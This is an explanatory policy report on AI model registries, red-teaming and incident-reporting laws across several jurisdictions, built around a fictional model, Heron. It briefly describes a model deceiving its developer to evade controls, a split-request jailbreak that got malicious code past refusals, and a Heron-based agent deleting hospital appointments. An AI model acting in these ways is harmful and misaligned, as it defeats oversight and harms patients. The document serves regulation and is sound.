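# Model registries, mandatory red-teaming and incident reporting for high-impact AI

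## What are these three requirements, and which AI systems do they cover?

Governments have begun to require model registration, red-teaming and incident reporting for high-impact AI systems, and they place these duties on developers. "High-impact AI system" covers any system that a law singles out for its capability, scale or use. A registry is an official record of models, systems or developers, with entries that must be filed and kept current. Red-teaming tests a system by having people or programs try to make it fail or cause harm. Incident reporting requires a developer to notify an authority after its system has contributed to serious harm and, under some laws, after certain dangerous behaviour that harmed nobody.

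All three requirements address the same problem, which is that a developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company. It holds the training records, the results of tests that went badly and the logs of misuse, while governments and the public mostly see what it chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, described "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices, testing before release and effects after release. The state's legislature agreed a few months later. In the findings that open *California SB 53* (reproduced by AGORA, 2025), it acknowledged that the major developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks, but said that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

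Public tallies of AI failures do little to close the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so the rise could come from more harm, more use of AI or more journalism. It would also miss any failure that a company caught and did not disclose.

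### How the three fit together

Tarn, a fictional company, trains a general-purpose model called Heron. Before releasing it, Tarn files a registry entry with the model's name and version, the legal entity responsible for it, and a contact person. Its red team spends three weeks attacking Heron and finds that the model refuses direct requests for malicious code but writes the code when the request is split into innocent-looking parts, so Tarn retrains it.

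Four months after release, a hospital's scheduling assistant, which another firm built on Heron, deletes several thousand appointments while trying to resolve a calendar clash. Patients miss treatment and some fall seriously ill. Tarn files an incident report, and the regulator matches the version number to the registry entry. A comparison with the test records shows that the red team had tested conversations but never a long session in which Heron could alter a live database. Without the registry, the regulator might be unable to trace the scheduling product named in the hospital's complaint to its underlying model. The incident report also prompts the red team to extend its tests beyond conversations.

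EU lawmakers expected such gaps. They wrote in *Recital 111*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that the full range of a model's capabilities could be better understood after it reaches the market. Bommasani and colleagues argued more generally that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious outcome, which is their main reason for wanting reports on systems in use.

The law has its own names for the events that trigger a report. In the EU a "serious incident" covers, in outline, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California and New York use "critical safety incident" for a narrower set of four events:

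- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

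If a clerk had restored the hospital's records within the hour, the deletion would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules that found no duty to report near misses. In California, the deception clause comes closest to such a duty.

### Who gets to see the information

Much of the dispute over these laws concerns the difference between giving information to a government and making it public. Confidentiality means limits on who may see what a developer has handed over. Auditability is the degree to which someone independent of the developer can check its claims against evidence. The two do not always conflict, because a rule can open a document to one of three audiences (the regulator, an independent auditor and the public) while closing it to another.

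In California, for example, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law, according to AGORA's text of the statute. The public gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. Independent auditors get no right of access; a large developer only has to state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. Developers may redact protected information, including trade secrets, from the documents the law requires them to publish. Trade secrets are facts that have commercial value because they are secret and that their owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the full text for five years.

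The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models makes a similar distinction. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days, but may publish only a summary of their model documentation or withhold it from the public entirely. An independent auditor can in principle see more than the regulator or the public. For example, an embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

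### How laws choose which systems to cover

No government imposes these duties on every AI system, since most are harmless and the paperwork would be too much for everyone involved. Lawmakers have chosen which systems to cover based mainly on the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue and the system's use.

Training computation is a count of arithmetic operations, roughly additions and multiplications. For the most common kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

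operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. If Heron has 250 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25, operations.

In California, a general-purpose model becomes a "frontier model" above 10^26 operations. New York's definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, is almost identical in wording. The figure dates back to President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which his successor rescinded. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the current official text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable general models.

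Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider of a model above the EU threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that Mishcon de Reya reproduces from an annex to the Act. These include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

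In California and New York, any frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment in which New York switched to revenue from computation, which it had first used to identify large developers as well. The revenue test spares small firms, but a developer's revenue reflects its ability to bear the cost of compliance and is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish a risk framework.

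The test based on a system's use is the oldest of these tests and the only one that can cover a small, ordinary program. The EU's "high-risk" category includes AI in listed areas such as hiring and the detection of cheating in exams (Annex III of the Act), and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I).

South Korea took a similar approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. This definition is narrower than the umbrella sense of the phrase. Businesses that offer such systems must manage risk, provide for human oversight and keep records of both. A separate computation threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations, triggers duties to assess and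 reduce risks over the system's life and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have applied to "high-impact systems" and left most of the definition to later regulations. Whoever was responsible for a system would have had to notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. According to the estimates that Schwab and colleagues use, California's threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered no developer in Canada, since Cohere, the main Canadian developer of general-purpose models, falls below it.

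That helps to explain why so many governments regulate how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They instead place duties on businesses that deploy, buy or host AI, over which they already had some authority.

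A developer's use of a model inside the company (internal use) can be enough to bring the model under the rules, even before any public release. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run of the required size, and large frontier developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. EU duties depend on placing a model "on the market", but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies against assuming that models kept in-house are out of scope. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports her warning, because it excludes models with systemic risk from the exception for models that a provider builds into its own systems for purely internal processes.

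### One model, several answers

Suppose that Tarn, which trained Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations, took in $200 million last year.

In the EU, Heron is at three times the threshold, so it counts as a model with systemic risk regardless of Tarn's revenue. Tarn must notify the Commission, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and evaluate Heron, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (the Act's wording, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). Tarn can try to rebut the presumption that Heron poses systemic risk with evidence about what the model can do.

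Heron stands at 30 percent of the threshold in California and New York, so it is not a frontier model and Tarn is not a frontier developer. Tarn would owe neither state an incident report under these laws even if Heron injured someone. Tripling Tarn's revenue to $600 million, above the $500 million threshold, would not change this, but enough further training would. Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. If Tarn used another 8 × 10^25 operations on them, Heron would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and Tarn would have to report critical safety incidents. With revenue still at $200 million, Tarn would not have to publish the framework or provide the summaries on internal use.

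A customer could turn Heron into a tool that scores job applicants. The European Commission classes a similar system as high-risk in its published examples. That system ranks candidates, and recruiters use the ranking as a primary input but may override it. The firm that provides the hiring tool is responsible for meeting the duties, which would be the same if the tool ran on a model a thousandth of Heron's size. South Korea's list of high-impact uses also includes hiring.

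### Are computation thresholds any good?

Heron's case looks odd because the EU classifies the model as a systemic risk, while California gives it no special treatment. The difference arises because California's training-compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and few people would defend training compute as a measure of danger.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so models below the threshold come to do what only models above it could do when lawmakers set it. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Computation also gets cheaper, so unremarkable models cross the threshold, which is the EU's current problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated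 regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite urging from experts and EU governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. No single number solves both problems, because raising the threshold would exclude unremarkable models but also more of the models that may pose serious risks despite using less computation.

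Computation used after training is even harder to account for, because the training total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computation a model uses while answering. Heron might spend 1,000 tokens on a problem or 100,000. The longer attempt takes at least a hundred times as much computation and may succeed where the shorter one fails, but Heron's training total is 3 × 10^25 in both cases.

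The argument for using computation is practical, because a developer can calculate it from the training plan before the model exists. A capability test requires a model to test, and its result depends on how hard the tester tried. California wrote this reasoning into its law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and it must prefer ones that a developer can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Computation does well on the first two criteria but is harder to verify than its defenders suggest. Schwab and colleagues were able to sort developers using published third-party estimates, so outsiders can make rough classifications, but an estimate cannot establish whether a model used 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26.

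Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer the EU's design to California's. The EU starts with the count but lets evidence about capability override it. California relies on the count alone, so Heron stays outside the law however capable it turns out to be.

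### The laws and their dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. It is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The rules moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

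The postponement covers the Act's sections on classification and on the main requirements. It does not cover the section on registration or the chapter on incident reporting, so on paper both have applied since 2 August 2026. But both duties cover systems "classified as high-risk", and the classification rules do not yet apply. The sensible reading is that neither duty covers any system before December 2027, though the text does not say so explicitly.

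The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, with two extra years for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

No US federal statute imposes any of the three duties specifically on frontier developers. China uses a different test, covering services offered to the public that can sway opinion or mobilise people.

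| Law | Covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Notification, adversarial testing, serious-incident reports | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses; safety components in regulated products | Risk management and testing, serious-incident reports; registration for most listed uses | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
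| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports, critical-safety-incident reports; risk framework for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same tests as California | As in California, with faster incident reports; large developers also register | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
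| South Korea AI Basic Act | Listed "high-impact" uses; systems at or above 10^26 operations | Risk management and human oversight; risk assessment and incident response for the largest systems | 22 January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Public services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing of the algorithm | 15 August 2023 |

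## What should a registry record, and what do existing registries record?

The regulator in the hospital case needed only Heron's name and version, the company behind it and a person to call. People who design registries usually want much more information, because they expect governments to use it for forecasting, enforcement and new rules as well as for tracing faults. The registries that governments have set up so far contain surprisingly little about models.

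### Two proposals

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued that registration was the natural first step towards ending governments' dependence on what companies choose to disclose. Governments already register corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Under the proposal, developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would give a secure government office a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The model and its data would stay with the developer. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services.

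The paper predicts that nearly all filings would come from companies that meant no harm. It argues that this would be useful, because anyone who evaded such a light requirement would deserve a closer look. That works only if somebody notices the missing filing, which is hard when outsiders cannot see who is training what, the main problem a registry is meant to solve.

Hadfield and three other researchers then developed a fuller version in a 2024 paper (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). *AI Model Registries* lists eleven kinds of information that a developer should file, and draws on registries for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material to justify them. The researchers tried to ask only for information that a government could use, and mostly for information that a developer already has.

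### What the file would contain

Every entry would identify the developer by its legal name, trade names, registration number, address and emergency contact. It would also give each version of the model a unique name and show whether that version is on the market or recalled. These details let a regulator serve legal papers on the right company and reach someone in an emergency. Nearly all of them are already in public company registers, so they raise few confidentiality concerns. The optional details are more sensitive, and include the company's owners, insurance, revenue from the model and major clients.

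The openness field covers the licence and whether outsiders can get the weights, the training data or the source code. A regulator would use it to find out whether anyone can still switch the model off. A company that runs a closed model can cut off access while it fixes a fault, but once the weights are public, other people have copies that the company can't control, and they can retrain them. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. The field contains no secrets, because anyone who can download a model already knows how open it is.

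The developer would report the model's total number of parameters, the average number active for each token, since some models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, and the computation used in training, including retraining and fine-tuning. These figures would have to be accurate to within 10 percent. A regulator needs the computation figure to decide which legal thresholds a model crosses, and the parameter count to check that figure and roughly estimate the model's capability. Rivals could use the same numbers to estimate what a model cost to build and run. McKernon and colleagues therefore count them as commercially sensitive and worry that publishing them would encourage developers to race each other.

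For training data, the developer would report the number of tokens, to within 5 percent, and tick the types of data used on a list that includes ordinary text, labelled images of people, voice recordings, genetic sequences and chemical toxicity data. A biosecurity agency could use a tick against genetic sequences to decide which models to examine. The developer would not have to disclose where the data came from or who owns the copyright. McKernon and colleagues feared that asking for this would delay the whole registry, because companies guard their datasets as a competitive asset and can be sued if they disclose a source. Leaving it out may be politically sensible, but the file would then not help a data-protection authority, or a novelist who suspects that her books are in the training set.

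Architecture, meaning the design of the network, is harder to record. The developer would list the general type, the number and kinds of layers, any external memory, and the kinds of input and output, in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from others but not enough for anyone to copy it. Regulators need some of this to interpret the parameter count, because an efficient design can outperform a larger model. But developers protect new designs more closely than almost anything else. They also have good reason to keep the description vague, and a regulator without specialist staff would struggle to notice.

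McKernon and colleagues compromised most on hardware. Knowing which data centres trained a model would help a government that wanted to regulate chips, but thieves and saboteurs could use a list of locations to choose targets. Governments do not always keep sensitive records and sites secure. The 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management affected 22.1 million records, and a nun and two pacifists once got into a site that held 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose recording total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider, and more tentatively the number and make of the chips. The provider's name may be the most practical of these items, since it gives the regulator a second company to question.

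In the security field, the developer would describe how it protects the weights, the private training data and the source code. McKernon and colleagues wanted governments to adopt a common scale for this protection, such as the security levels that the research organisation RAND devised for model weights. A regulator could then check whether a model that might help someone make a pathogen is protected well enough for that risk. Few people should be able to read this field, because a detailed answer would be very useful to an attacker.

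McKernon and colleagues would not require any particular evaluation for registration, because they thought the science too immature. Developers would file the results of the tests they had chosen to run, including successful attempts to get round their safeguards and, where possible, the result for every test item. A regulator could then compare methods across companies and see which dangers nobody had tested for. A leak of this field would do more damage than a leak of any other, because readers could copy the successful attacks. Even if the results stay confidential, they may mislead the regulator, because a developer that tests little has little to report, and the most careless company may therefore list the fewest problems.

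The field on functions is for a few sentences on what the model does, any major alternative uses the developer came across, and links to public documentation. Regulators of drugs, pesticides and medical devices also ask for the intended use. For a general-purpose model, the intended use is not very informative ("generates text in response to prompts"), and both regulators and malicious readers would learn more from the alternative uses.

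Finally, the developer would describe its monitoring after release, listing the safety metrics it tracks, the levels that trigger a response, what the response is and when it would tell the authorities. If Tarn had filed this for Heron, the regulator could have found out before the hospital did that Tarn had no alarm for mass deletions. The exact trigger levels should stay confidential, because someone who knows that a hundred suspicious requests an hour set off the alarm could stay just below that number.

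### When to file, and what counts as a new model

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before giving the public access to it. They chose this point because the reported figures are more reliable by then and many experimental models never reach the public. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals its weights or its developer loses control of it in testing. There was also precedent for earlier registration, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires new drugs to be registered before clinical trials, and American pesticide makers must register before they start manufacturing. The drawback of waiting until deployment is that a model used only internally would never be registered.

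Twice a year, the developer would correct the entry or confirm that it was still accurate. The US Commerce Department had just proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would put companies under constant administrative pressure for little gain. They thought yearly updates would leave the entry out of date for months at a time.

Deciding what counts as a new model is harder. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and has since grown to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family and fully describe only the most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20 percent in parameters, computation or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of some dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would only add its name.

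Suppose Tarn builds a successor to Heron with 280 billion parameters, 12 percent more than Heron, and trains it on 22 trillion tokens, 10 percent more. Computation grows with the product of parameters and tokens, and 1.12 × 1.10 ≈ 1.23, so the successor uses about 23 percent more computation than Heron. It therefore needs a full entry, even though neither increase alone reaches 20 percent.

However, the rule compares each version with the best one so far, so a developer could double its computation in four steps of 19 percent (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0) without filing a full entry. The twice-yearly update should reveal this within six months, but measuring the 20 percent from the last full entry would be simpler.

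A family would also close to new models after two years. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. Over two years it would fall to between an eighth and a sixth of the original amount, so a model built two years after Heron with the same numbers could be far more capable. To discourage companies from putting all their models in one family to save paperwork, every model in a family would have to meet the strictest obligations that apply to any of them.

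### A registry without a licence

Neither proposal lets the government reject a model. The government only receives information, whereas under a licensing system it would judge each product before it went on sale. McKernon and colleagues preferred a registry because nobody yet knew which safety standards to impose, and they thought a registry would help governments find out.

Registration is closer to licensing than it looks, because Hadfield and colleagues listed removal from the register among the penalties for deceptive filings. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so removal would take the model off the market. But the government could remove a model only because its paperwork was false or inadequate, not because it thought the model unsafe.

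Customers would do most of the enforcement. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that the models they use are on the register, much as American employers verify that new staff may legally work and banks verify who their clients are. Developers would also face fines set as a share of turnover, but the main threat is that nobody could lawfully buy from them. The duty applies only to models above the registry's thresholds, so a hospital that searches for a model and finds nothing can't tell whether the developer has broken the law or the model falls below them. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to guarantee by contract that the model is on the register or does not need to be.

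For this to work, the public must be able to look up some of what a registry records. McKernon and colleagues would let anyone check whether a particular developer has registered a particular model, but would restrict everything else to approved government staff. They argued that the details could help competitors and attackers, and thought that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would attract less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. That would be convenient for governments and developers, but not obviously good for anyone else. The precedents they cite are also more open than their proposal. The FDA publishes basic information about approved drugs while withholding proprietary details, and the EU's chemicals register publishes a substance's classification and labelling while withholding its full composition.

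### What governments actually record

New York's new register is the closest to operating. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large frontier developers must file by 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, runs the portal.

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement need only give the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or who held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded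 company must list only holders of 50 percent or more, and many have no such holder.

The section does not require the company to name any model, even though the company must renew its statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. It must also renew the statement every two years and after any material change. The statement must include anything else the office requires, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules. On a natural reading, the office could require model names and computation figures without new legislation.

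The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law leaves open whether the list will include their owners. The office may impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07 percent of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. McKernon and colleagues, who wanted fines large enough to hurt companies, cite the EU's data-protection law, under which the maximum fine for the same company would be 4 percent of revenue, or $20 million.

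The EU's database is for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, so it will hold many ordinary programs and few frontier models. Article 49 of the AI Act requires the provider to register before putting such a system on the market, and a public authority that uses one must register its use. On the sensible reading of the postponement, none of this begins before December 2027. The entries, set out in Annex VIII, include the provider's details, the system's trade name and status, its intended purpose, the countries where it is on sale, a brief account of the data it uses and how it operates, and normally the instructions for use. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn what a screening tool is for and roughly how it works, which is more than McKernon and colleagues suggested when they described the database as mainly a contact directory. She might not learn that the tool runs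 on Heron, because Annex VIII does not expressly require providers to name the underlying model.

Article 71 opens the database to the public, except for entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Providers of high-risk systems in those areas file a shorter entry in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. There are good security reasons for this, but it also means that the people with the most at stake, such as an asylum seeker whose application a system has assessed, cannot look that system up.

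General-purpose models follow a separate route. The draft Act that Hadfield and colleagues discussed would have put foundation models (the draft's term for large general models) in a public database, and they objected that some commercial details deserved protection. Article 52 of the final Act instead requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computation threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, and to include the information that shows this. Since Tarn can calculate Heron's computation from its training plan, it may have to notify the Commission before training ends, much earlier than under the American proposals. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The provider records details such as architecture and parameters in technical documentation, which it keeps and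 gives to the EU's AI Office on request.

China has the longest experience with registries of any of these governments. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, announced in 2021, require services that can sway opinion or mobilise people to file within ten working days of launch. A filing gives the provider's name, the type of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. Later rules extended the system to generative AI and added a security assessment. McKernon and colleagues judged that the main purpose was to manage the effect of AI on public opinion, for which parameter counts are of little use. But the lists are public, and since 2024 the country's internet regulator has told providers of generative AI applications to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. The hospital's regulator needed this information, but neither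 American proposal has a similar requirement for products built on somebody else's model.

The US federal government once had reporting requirements closer to the proposals. Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their current and planned training, their physical and digital security, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' computing power and their location, which McKernon and colleagues thought too dangerous to collect. The Commerce Department proposed to implement these requirements through quarterly reports, which would also have covered plans for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. His administration has since drawn up its own framework for advanced models.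 According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in October 2026, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers or what it records.

In the table, a dash means the rule does not list the field, and "on request" means the provider keeps the information in its technical documentation.

| Field | New York, section 1428 | EU database, high-risk systems | EU notification, general-purpose models | China, algorithm filing | US order of 2023 (revoked) |
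|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Names, addresses, owners, three contacts | Name, address, contact details | Yes | Name | Yes |
| Openness | – | – | On request | – | Who owns and holds the weights |
| Parameters | – | – | On request | – | – |
| Computation | – | – | Evidence of crossing the threshold | – | Current and planned training |
| Training data | – | Brief account of data the system uses | On request | – | – |
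| Architecture | – | Brief account of how it operates | On request | Type of algorithm | – |
| Hardware | – | – | – | – | Location and capacity of large clusters |
| Security | – | – | – | – | Physical and digital protection |
| Evaluations | – | Declaration of conformity; any certificate | On request | Self-assessment report | Red-team results |
| Functions | – | Intended purpose, instructions | On request | Type of service, field of application | – |
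| Monitoring | – | – | – | – | – |
| Who can read it | Public list of filers; the rest mainly for the office | Public, apart from the secure section | The Commission; public list of models | Authorities; public list of filings | Federal government |

The developer's identity is the only field that every regime collects, so a company that filed everywhere now could reuse little more than its name and address. McKernon and colleagues had hoped that registering in several countries would be hardly more work than registering in one.

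### Do entries go stale?

Developers update models after release, sometimes without changing the name. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists two technical problems as unsolved because of such changes: what a registry should store about deployed systems, and how anyone would verify that information.

The objection is strongest for changes that leave the model itself unaltered. A business can give a model new instructions, connect it to a database or let it run for hours instead of minutes, and the model's behaviour may change a great deal while its parameters, computation and training data remain the same. McKernon and colleagues' 20 percent rule would not cover any of these changes. Tarn's entry could have been accurate in every field on the day Heron deleted the hospital's appointments. The other firm had given Heron access to them, and Tarn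 may not have known.

More frequent updates would not help much with that. Requiring updates after specific events would help more. New York already requires a renewal after any material change to the filed information, but that information is only about the company. A model registry could apply the same rule to a new tool, a new kind of access or a retrained version. It could also store a fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the file containing its exact weights, so that a regulator could at least establish later which version was running.

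The objection also applies more to some fields than to others. The responsible company's name rarely changes, and the figure for a model's training computation changes only with further training. Evaluations and descriptions of a system's functions go out of date much faster. A registry can therefore be a good record of who made a system even when its account of the system's behavior is out of date, so a regulator who consults one after an accident should treat the evaluations as evidence of how the system behaved when it was tested.

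### Does anyone check what developers file?

Registry laws and proposals mostly do not provide for checking what developers report. Section 1428 penalises false information but does not require New York's office to inspect anything. McKernon and colleagues would require the computation figure to come within 10 percent of "an independent assessment", but do not say who would carry it out. In the US programme for dangerous pathogens, which they describe as a precedent, officials inspect laboratories to confirm their disclosures and run background checks on key staff.

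Verifying what a registry records takes more than hiring inspectors. Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data, computation and a model's properties as open problems. An inspector can count pathogen vials in a freezer, but has no comparably simple way to confirm that a model was trained on 20 trillion tokens rather than 60 trillion.

Still, a regulator can use arithmetic to check whether an entry's figures are consistent. Suppose that Tarn wanted to stay below the EU's threshold and reported 9 × 10^24 operations for Heron. If the entry also gave 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the usual formula (six times their product) would yield 3 × 10^25, more than three times the reported figure. Honest rounding could not explain the difference, because even with every number at the limit of its permitted error, reported computation could be only about 22 percent below the formula's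 result. Unusual training methods could widen the gap, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but does not prove that the developer lied.

The hardware field allows another check. Suppose Tarn reports a cluster capable of 10^19 operations a second, and training typically achieves 40 percent of a cluster's capacity. Training Heron would then have taken 3 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. In a full year the same cluster could deliver nearly 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough to put a model over California's threshold. If the cloud provider's records showed that Tarn had trained a single model on it all year, Tarn would need to explain the discrepancy.

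A developer that falsified all the numbers consistently would pass the first of these checks, and one that owned its own data centre could probably pass both. But it would have to keep its false entries consistent across several fields, and each one would be evidence against it if an employee talked or an accident led to an investigation. Corporate tax works in roughly this way, since few returns are audited but companies caught lying face serious penalties. A registry would need serious penalties too, and $1,000 a day is too low.

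### A specimen entry

The entry below fills in McKernon and colleagues' eleven fields for Heron, as Tarn might have done after the hospital incident. It departs from their proposal in two ways. First, it makes public the fields that carry little risk, as the EU does for most high-risk systems, along with a summary of what the developer tested. The summary might give an attacker a hint, but the firm that built the scheduling assistant would also have learned from it that nobody had tried Heron on a live database. Second, it requires the list of major customers, because the hospital's complaint named a product and not a model.

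"Regulator" means any authorised official at the registry. "Named officials" means a short list of people with security clearance.

| Field | Entry | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tarn Ltd; registered office; company number | Anyone |
| Emergency contact | Head of safety; telephone line staffed day and night | Regulator |
| Model and status | Heron family, version 1.1; on the market since 16 March 2026 | Anyone |
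| Openness | Closed: Tarn does not release the weights, training data or source code | Anyone |
| Parameters | 250 billion, all active for each token | Regulator |
| Computation | 3 × 10^25 operations, including fine-tuning | Regulator |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens; text and computer code; no biological or chemical data | Types: anyone. Amount: regulator |
| Architecture | Transformer (the standard design for language models); text in, text out; no external memory | Regulator |
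| Hardware | Rented cluster, 10^19 operations a second; name of the cloud provider | Regulator |
| Security | Level reached on the common scale; measures that protect the weights | Level: regulator. Measures: named officials |
| Evaluations, summary | Three weeks of red-teaming before release, in conversations only; no long sessions with access to live databases | Anyone |
| Evaluations, results | An early version wrote malicious code when testers split the request into innocent-looking parts; Tarn retrained it; prompts and success rates attached | Named officials |
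| Functions | Answers questions, drafts text and code, operates software through tools that customers connect | Anyone |
| Major customers | Eleven firms, including the maker of the hospital's scheduling assistant | Regulator |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks for misuse; since July 2026, an alert when Heron deletes many records in one session | Outline: anyone. Trigger levels: named officials |
| Last confirmed | 15 September 2026; monitoring and customers amended | Anyone |

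## What do laws that call for red-teaming require?

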